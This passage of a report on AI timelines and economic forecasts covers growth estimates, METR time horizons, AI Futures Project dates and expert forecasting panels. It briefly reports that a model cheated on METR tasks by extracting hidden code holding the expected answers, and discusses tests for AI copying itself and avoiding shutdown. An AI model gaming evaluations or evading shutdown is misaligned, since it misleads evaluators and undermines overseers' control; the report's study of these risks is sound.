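| 50% | 7.2% | 13% | 24% |
| 100% | 14% | 27% | 48% |

The result is proportional to every input, and Acemoglu's inputs are based on early tools. He got the 27% by averaging results from two studies of early AI assistants, and took the 23% from a study of computer vision. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also estimated the effect from the tasks AI can do and the share worth automating. They got gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly seven to twenty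 times Acemoglu's figure.

Even the bottom right cell, where AI does every task at a tenth of the labour cost, is only 4% a year for a decade. The formula is unreliable for changes that large, because it assumes each task's share of the economy stays the same. More importantly, every cell shows a one-off gain, after which growth returns to its old rate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the strongest criticism of the estimate, which is that the paper dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, although even a mild change, such as making research more dependent on computing, might double productivity growth. Since no choice of inputs can make the formula produce accelerating growth, its low result is not evidence that growth won't accelerate.

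### Technologies that do research

Technologies before AI helped their own progress a little, since steam pumps drained the mines that supplied their coal and engineers use computers to design chips, but people still had to come up with the ideas. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research directly, with examples including protein science, the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and AI research itself.

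AI is also improving much faster than the precedents did. The coal needed for a given amount of steam power fell 15-fold between Watt's time and the early twentieth century, or about 2% a year. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times as efficient every year. If steam spread slowly mainly because the engines took so long to improve, AI should spread faster.

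Early uptake of generative AI has been faster than that of electric motors. Generative AI assisted about 3% of American work hours in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, while electric motors took 17 years to reach a similar share of factory power. But an hour counts as "assisted" even if AI did very little, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. AI reached people quickly because they already had computers and phones. Reorganising a company around it is slower, more like rebuilding a factory to use electric motors.

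Garfinkel (2023) accepts in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that general-purpose technologies usually take effect gradually, but argues that if AI replaces human labour in most areas, the closest precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The right reference class therefore depends on how capable AI becomes, which is part of what the forecaster is trying to predict. Someone who places AI alongside electricity has already assumed that it will mostly help workers instead of replacing them.

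### Fast capability, slow diffusion

The history of electricity shows how long factories took to use motors well, but not how soon AI will match people at cognitive tasks. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 could therefore apply computing's 25-year lag and expect the economic transformation around 2055. Adoption lags barely affect the date of Davidson's AGI, which only has to exist at an affordable cost, but they could greatly delay Cotra's transformative AI, which has to speed up growth tenfold.

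But a lag of 25 years would be surprising after AGI. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which reports Crafts's research, lists three causes of past lags: the technology improved gradually, equipment became cheaper only slowly, and firms needed time to reorganise. By the time AGI costs no more than a human worker, the first two causes are largely gone. AGI could also help with the third, since planning a reorganisation is cognitive work, and new companies could build themselves around AI from the start. Some delay is still likely, because regulation, construction and gaining customers' trust would take time.

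AI doesn't have to spread far to affect AI research, because a handful of companies do most of that research and can use a new model before anyone else has access to it. AI could therefore speed up its own development for several years while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

### What the 2026 data show

So far, building AI has affected the American economy more visibly than using it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP. He estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported, or by 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending and would have happened even if AI turned out to be useless. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

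American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and Furman's rough estimate is that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period (Feng Difan, Yicai, July 2026). If so, the economy has already had about half of the 1% gain that Acemoglu's calculation allows over a decade. Furman expects productivity to grow by around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

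Other evidence is weaker still. Labour productivity rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment, rose by just 0.07% over the same period. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

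These numbers fit the electricity comparison, but they would also be normal early in a much faster transition. Furman says some firms are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI and have not yet succeeded. Most firms barely use it, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between AI following electricity and AI replacing most cognitive work by the early 2030s, and thinks small national gains by 2026 were 95% likely on the slower path and 80% likely on the faster one. Seeing small gains then raises the probability of the slower path only to 54%.

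Software is a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and their output is easy to track. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The full set of tools raised commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, but projects by 50% and finished releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

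Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with that elasticity and equal weight on code and review, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless people do more reviewing or AI takes it over.

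Estimates like Acemoglu's depend heavily on the measure of output. If developers work the same hours, 180% more commits means 64% less labour per commit, while 30% more releases means 23% less labour per release. The saving per release is slightly below the 27% that Acemoglu assumed, even though the tools are far better than the ones he had data on.

In a fast transition, agents should take over more of the later stages, so a larger share of each gain should reach the finished product. That had not happened in these data, where autocomplete tools raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, and the interactive agents that followed raised them by 109% and 20%. This is better evidence for slow diffusion than the national statistics. But the effect of one agent, Claude Code, rose sharply after a stronger model came out near the end of the study, so the pattern may not last. A company using AI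 for its own research also doesn't need to find customers for the software.

### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. They asked about American economic growth both in general and in a "rapid" scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, the economists gave that scenario a 14% chance.

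| Group | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The median economist expects AI that outperforms people at most tasks to add about one percentage point to annual growth. Over a decade, that adds up to roughly 10%, the same gain Acemoglu's formula gives if AI does a fifth of all tasks at a tenth of the labour cost. The forecast is hard to defend if AI is both widely used and much cheaper than people. It makes sense if AI spreads slowly or ends up only slightly cheaper, which the scenario allows because it only requires AI to be no more expensive than people.

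The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that adoption is slow and uneven, citing electrification, cars and personal computers. Many respondents were therefore already using this reference class, so the survey is not independent support for it. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that they displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have kept the forecasts close to those rates. The economists were still far from certain, and their combined distribution for the rapid scenario gives a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed 8.4%.

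The survey also shows that beliefs about AI's capability and its economic impact are only loosely connected. Most of the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16% of the variation, and disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounted for only 0.3%. Some of the 16% may reflect different readings of the scenarios. But when another of the institute's panels considered the same scenarios in February 2026, its members thought rapid progress was more likely than the economists did and still gave almost the same economic forecasts.

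## Extrapolating AI's own recent progress

The forecasters who expect transformative AI soonest measure what successive AI models can do and extrapolate the trend, making little use of comparisons with steam, electricity or the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's current forecasting model, argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence of how much effective compute AGI requires than comparisons with the brain are.

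Extrapolating AI's recent progress uses the evidence that Davidson's prior leaves out. But the record is only a few years long, and the forecast depends heavily on which of those years the forecaster includes.

### METR's time horizon

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on tasks from those fields. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve of the form

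P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then H × 4^(−1/b), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it times to new hires, who know nothing about the project and so take longer than a regular employee would. An AI with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do whatever a regular employee does in two hours.

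METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best models then had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the tasks and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time with the original tasks | With the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
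| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days. Both doubling times come from the same chart. Choosing between them is a small version of the reference class problem, because the forecaster must decide whether models from 2019 belong in the same class as those from 2026.

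Some of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the tasks rather than in the AI. METR's revised task set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper although neither model had changed. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

Task lengths are least certain for the longest tasks, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

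METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

### From a horizon to a date

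The AI Futures Project first forecasts an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest way to date this is to guess what horizon it requires and count the doublings:

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon).

In May 2026 METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching a horizon of one work-year would take 9.3 more doublings. That is 37 months if each doubling takes four months, or 51 months if each takes five and a half. Reaching three work-years would take 44 or 60 months, respectively.

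| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | Oct 2027 | Apr 2028 | Jan 2029 | Sep 2029 |
| One work-year | Aug 2028 | Jun 2029 | Aug 2030 | Oct 2031 |
| Three work-years | Jan 2029 | Jan 2030 | May 2031 | Sep 2032 |
| 100 work-years | Apr 2030 | Sep 2031 | Sep 2033 | Sep 2035 |

All these dates start from the same measurement. Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, has raised the possibilities in both the top and bottom rows, asking whether a one-month horizon is enough for automation or whether it needs a 100-year horizon. Big software projects take years, but engineers divide them into pieces. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most of a company's coding divides up like that, a fairly short horizon may be enough.

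The dates also depend on the choice of success rate. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task will complete five in a row only about a third of the time. Using the 50% horizon instead would make every date in the table earlier. With b at 1, the difference would be two doublings, or eight months at four months per doubling.

The table also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity.

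Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches one work-year after 25 months, instead of the 37 it would take if every doubling took four months. It reaches 100 work-years after 33 months and infinity after 40, so whether automation requires one work-year or a hundred changes the forecast by only about eight months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, even one work-year takes 57 months.

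METR found that a plain exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which is one kind of superexponential. Progress has since sped up on other measures too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A one-off change of pace fits that finding at least as well as steadily shrinking doubling times do. Kokotajlo leaned towards the one-off explanation in December 2025 but still preferred a superexponential trend on theoretical grounds. Switching to a plain exponential would have moved his model's date for coding automation from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed a four-month doubling time.

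### From automated coding to automated research

The project's full model measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. The required horizon determines how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The model then simulates how quickly a company reaches that amount, given its computing power, staff and help from AI. The trend slows when compute grows more slowly and accelerates when AI speeds up research.

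Once coding is automated, the remaining obstacle is "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding speeds up experiments but doesn't improve the choice of which to run, so the model separately estimates how fast AI's taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. At that point the company has a superhuman AI researcher and no longer needs human researchers.

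*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* takes only some of its parameters from data and describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". The forecasters then adjust the model's output by judgement. In August 2026, three of them published dates for the automated coder in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
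|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 |
| Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 |

These three people work together and share a model and most of their evidence, yet their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. The data constrain the early dates fairly well, but each forecaster's estimate of how long automation might take if the trend breaks still depends largely on their prior.

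### How the dates moved

The December 2025 revision moved the dates later, mainly because the project had rebuilt its model. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute needed for experiments. Updated parameters, mostly for the horizon trend, accounted for the rest. The project acknowledged that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

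Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the dates had moved earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time there was new evidence, as Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required horizon from three work-years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change is a judgement about what the measure means, since no measurement shows what horizon an automated coder needs.

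In the simple calculation, going from three work-years at 5.5 months per doubling to one work-year at four months brings the date forward by 23 months, with roughly 16 due to the faster doubling and 7 to the lower requirement. The 16 months don't purely reflect new evidence, because METR's revised tasks had shortened the measured doubling time for reasons unrelated to the new models.

By August the project had come to see "huge weaknesses" in the time horizon, above all that nobody knew what value to aim for. It added two other yardsticks, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Its simple uplift model assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

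months = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028.

| Assumptions | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32, as in the full model | Sep 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4, doubling every 3.5 months | May 2027 |
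| Current uplift of 1.04 | Apr 2030 |

The required uplift hardly matters here, which is an advantage over the time horizon, but the current uplift matters a great deal, and people disagree about it. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who Lifland and colleagues suspect overestimated it. The figure of 1.04 comes from an experiment by METR (2026), in which AI cut task times by 4% for newly recruited developers and by 18% for returning ones, though neither result clearly differs from zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is larger, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

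The growth rate has a similar problem. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 in one round and at 4 seven months later. The earlier figure is a median among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so they are not strictly comparable.

The AI Futures Project's revenue method uses a past trend in which revenue rose tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster still has to guess how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share the same projections of effective compute. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously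 picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

### The estimate behind the November forecast

The largest revision followed a study of a single company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

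METR guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The team then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

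| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Feb 2027 |
| Trend in research taste | Jul or Sep 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each point of capability | Jul or Dec 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

These methods share much of their evidence, and most of it comes from Anthropic. If the company's data are skewed in one direction, the methods could all be wrong in the same way. The full model also gives a later date when the team adds the condition that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May.

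*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the study. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth in effective compute and hardware stays on trend, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report working about twelve times as fast.

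A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with METR's experiment, where the gains were at most modest. Both could be right, since the developers in the experiment used older public models, while Anthropic's researchers have stronger internal models and far more computing power to run them. But if researchers are not working several times faster, either AI is causing less of the acceleration than METR thinks or the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

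### How AI 2027 has fared

The project had already published a much more specific set of predictions, the scenario AI 2027, in April 2025. It describes events month by month, with AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario is faster than the team's median forecast. *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year but had a median of 2028, and suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

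Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well, but the predicted consolidation of China's AI companies under the state had not happened by August.

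The scenario's accuracy on time horizons depends on which curve counts as its prediction. Progress was 66% as fast as the project's published graph showed, but that graph contained an error. It was 104% as fast as the project's model actually implied. Whichever curve is used, the scenario as a whole has predicted the direction of events well but has been somewhat too fast.

In November the comparison reversed, when Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI puts the world five months ahead of AI 2027. Most of the grading used other metrics. In August, AI's effect on software research had been one of the measures furthest behind schedule, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how large that effect was when the scenario began. The claim to be ahead of schedule therefore depends mainly on METR's estimate.

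### Whether the trend will last

Forecasters who rely on a short trend have to consider that it may break. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests expecting a trend to last about as long as it already has, which is the Lindy effect. The formula that Gott and Laplace share gives a trend that has lasted T months a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t months. The fast trend in time horizons began around the start of 2024, so it was 28 months old in May 2026 and had a 43% chance of lasting the 37 months needed to reach one work-year. The slower trend since 2019 needs 65 months to get there, but its chance of lasting that long was higher, at 57%, because it is older. A trend could also break upward, as happened in 2024.

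One reason to expect a slowdown is that much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand it quickly because it began as a small part of their computing budget, but they can't keep expanding it as quickly once it is most of the budget. Kokotajlo made this argument in December 2025 and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was still 3.6 months.

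Growth in computing power and staff may slow as well. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that at 65% of AI 2027's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and staff, it would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030, a delay of a year or less.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, which is not true of most jobs. METR later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

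If AI is worse at messy work by a constant factor, the forecast changes less than one might expect. If the horizon on real projects is a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks, catching up takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months per doubling. If it is a hundredth, catching up takes 27 months. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which supports the assumption of a constant factor.

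A more serious possibility is that some skills improve at a slower *rate*. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. METR tested some of these harder-to-check skills for its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

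This matters less for the automated coder than for the superhuman AI researcher, which needs this kind of judgement. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But those tasks also had checkable answers, so the results don't show how quickly AI is improving on tasks without them.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

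Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration.

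The evidence for acceleration is weaker if only public models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses several explanations for that jump, including that Mythos was a bigger model, and considers a feedback loop from AI-assisted research less likely. Mowshowitz replies that the newer internal models rule out the single-jump explanation, but few people outside Anthropic can check those models' scores.

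The forecast therefore depends partly on how far to trust METR. A 4% probability is odds of 1 to 24, so someone who had believed Kokotajlo's model in August would need evidence 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one to reach even odds. If METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time when it was real, it would have to report one by mistake no more than about 3% of the time. That is a demanding standard for an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Someone who had already doubted the model could accept METR's estimate more easily, and there was some reason to doubt it, because Anthropic had put its own speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report.

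## What forecasting panels predict, and how they have scored

Someone who can't judge METR's evidence may prefer to rely on a panel of forecasters. A panel's answers also show which starting points informed people use, and comparing old answers with what happened shows how accurate forecasts from those starting points have been.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel that gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, and surveys the panel's members every month. They include more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers) and 60 superforecasters. The institute also asks members of the public the same questions.

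### Why 2050 is not the halfway date

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40%, and the chance by 2065 from 75% to 60%. The date for even odds moves to about 2057. The median superforecaster also considered such agreement 80% likely, and gave a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

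The next table compares the results with two priors from earlier sections. Both count calendar years from 1956 and assume that 2026 ends without AGI.

| AGI by | Median expert | Laplace's rule | Davidson's prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 15% | 3.4% |
| 2050 | 40% | 25% | 6.1% |
| 2065 | 60% | 35% | 9.6% |
| 2100 | 80% | 51% | 17% |

The median expert gives AGI a higher probability than even Laplace's rule, which critics reject as too optimistic. To move from Davidson's 6.1% to the experts' 40%, someone would need evidence about ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but their forecast is far higher than the failures since 1956 alone would suggest.

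### Asking about the reference class directly

The institute also asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. This is close to asking them which past technologies AI belongs with.

| Level | Example | Experts' average | Superforecasters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
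| 8: technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Electricity is the most popular comparison, but it receives only about a third of the probability. The institute has also used the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so levels 9 and 10 together roughly match the usual definition of transformative AI. On that reading, the average expert gives transformative AI a 35% chance by 2040.

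The 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference arises because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. Some experts may also expect AI to match agriculture's impact without meeting the panel's standard for AGI. But the 35% is also hard to reconcile with the modest growth forecasts the institute collected in February. People may think differently about AI when asked to compare it with agriculture than when asked about GDP.

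The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. In 2025 superforecasters most often considered "technology of the decade" the most likely level, but nine months later it was "technology of the century". These forecasters changed their reference class as AI improved.

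### Problems with the wording

In the panel's first survey, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match for what happened. It then reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on a forum pointed out that the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", and therefore that most will not, would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will.

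The institute accepted this criticism and corrected the report. According to the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the *best match*, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and agreed to make this clearer. The reply explains how panelists who expected slower progress could answer, but calling such a scenario slow may still have influenced what respondents considered a normal pace.

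The AGI question avoids the first problem because it asks for a probability, but its definition is inconsistent. In the institute's announcement, AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes the milestone as beating top human performance, which is much harder.

Wording affects forecasts most when the probabilities are very small. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Wording probably affects experienced forecasters less, but it would be unwise to read much into the difference between a forecast of 0.1% and one of 0.01%.

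### Eight weeks of argument

Medians also don't show how much panelists disagree, and more discussion may not reduce the disagreement. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and had incentives to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

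Some readers blamed a lack of serious engagement, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 examining their disagreement. The institute found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants debated on a forum and held regular one-to-one video calls, where each summarised the other's views. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31.

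The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The gap remained because the groups had started very far apart. Conversation rarely provides the evidence needed to move from 0.12% to 20%, which would have to be about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

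The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shrink the disagreement. The best of about 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar group will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues show its effect on a typical pair, a sceptic whose forecast is 0.2% and a concerned participant whose forecast is 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, the sceptic moves to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, which widens the gap. If it doesn't, the concerned participant drops to 19.4% and the gap narrows. When the two results are weighted by how likely the pair considers each, the gap shrinks on average by about one percentage point, or 5%.

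Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned participants lowering their forecasts if nothing happens. The median sceptic would raise their forecast tenfold after a positive finding, from 0.1% to 1%, but would still be far below the other group. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes.

One reason is that both groups already expected very capable AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

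### Base rates and the burden of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the disagreement is about more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. To the sceptics, human extinction this century seemed extraordinary because humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent.

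Both groups also tended to multiply probabilities, but sceptics multiplied the chances of everything that would have to go wrong, while concerned participants multiplied the chances of everything that would have to go right. To illustrate with invented numbers, if catastrophe requires five independent failures, each 25% likely, its probability is 0.1%. If survival requires five independent safeguards, each 95% reliable, all five hold 77% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 23%. Neither set of assumptions looks outlandish, yet the results are close to the two groups' starting medians.

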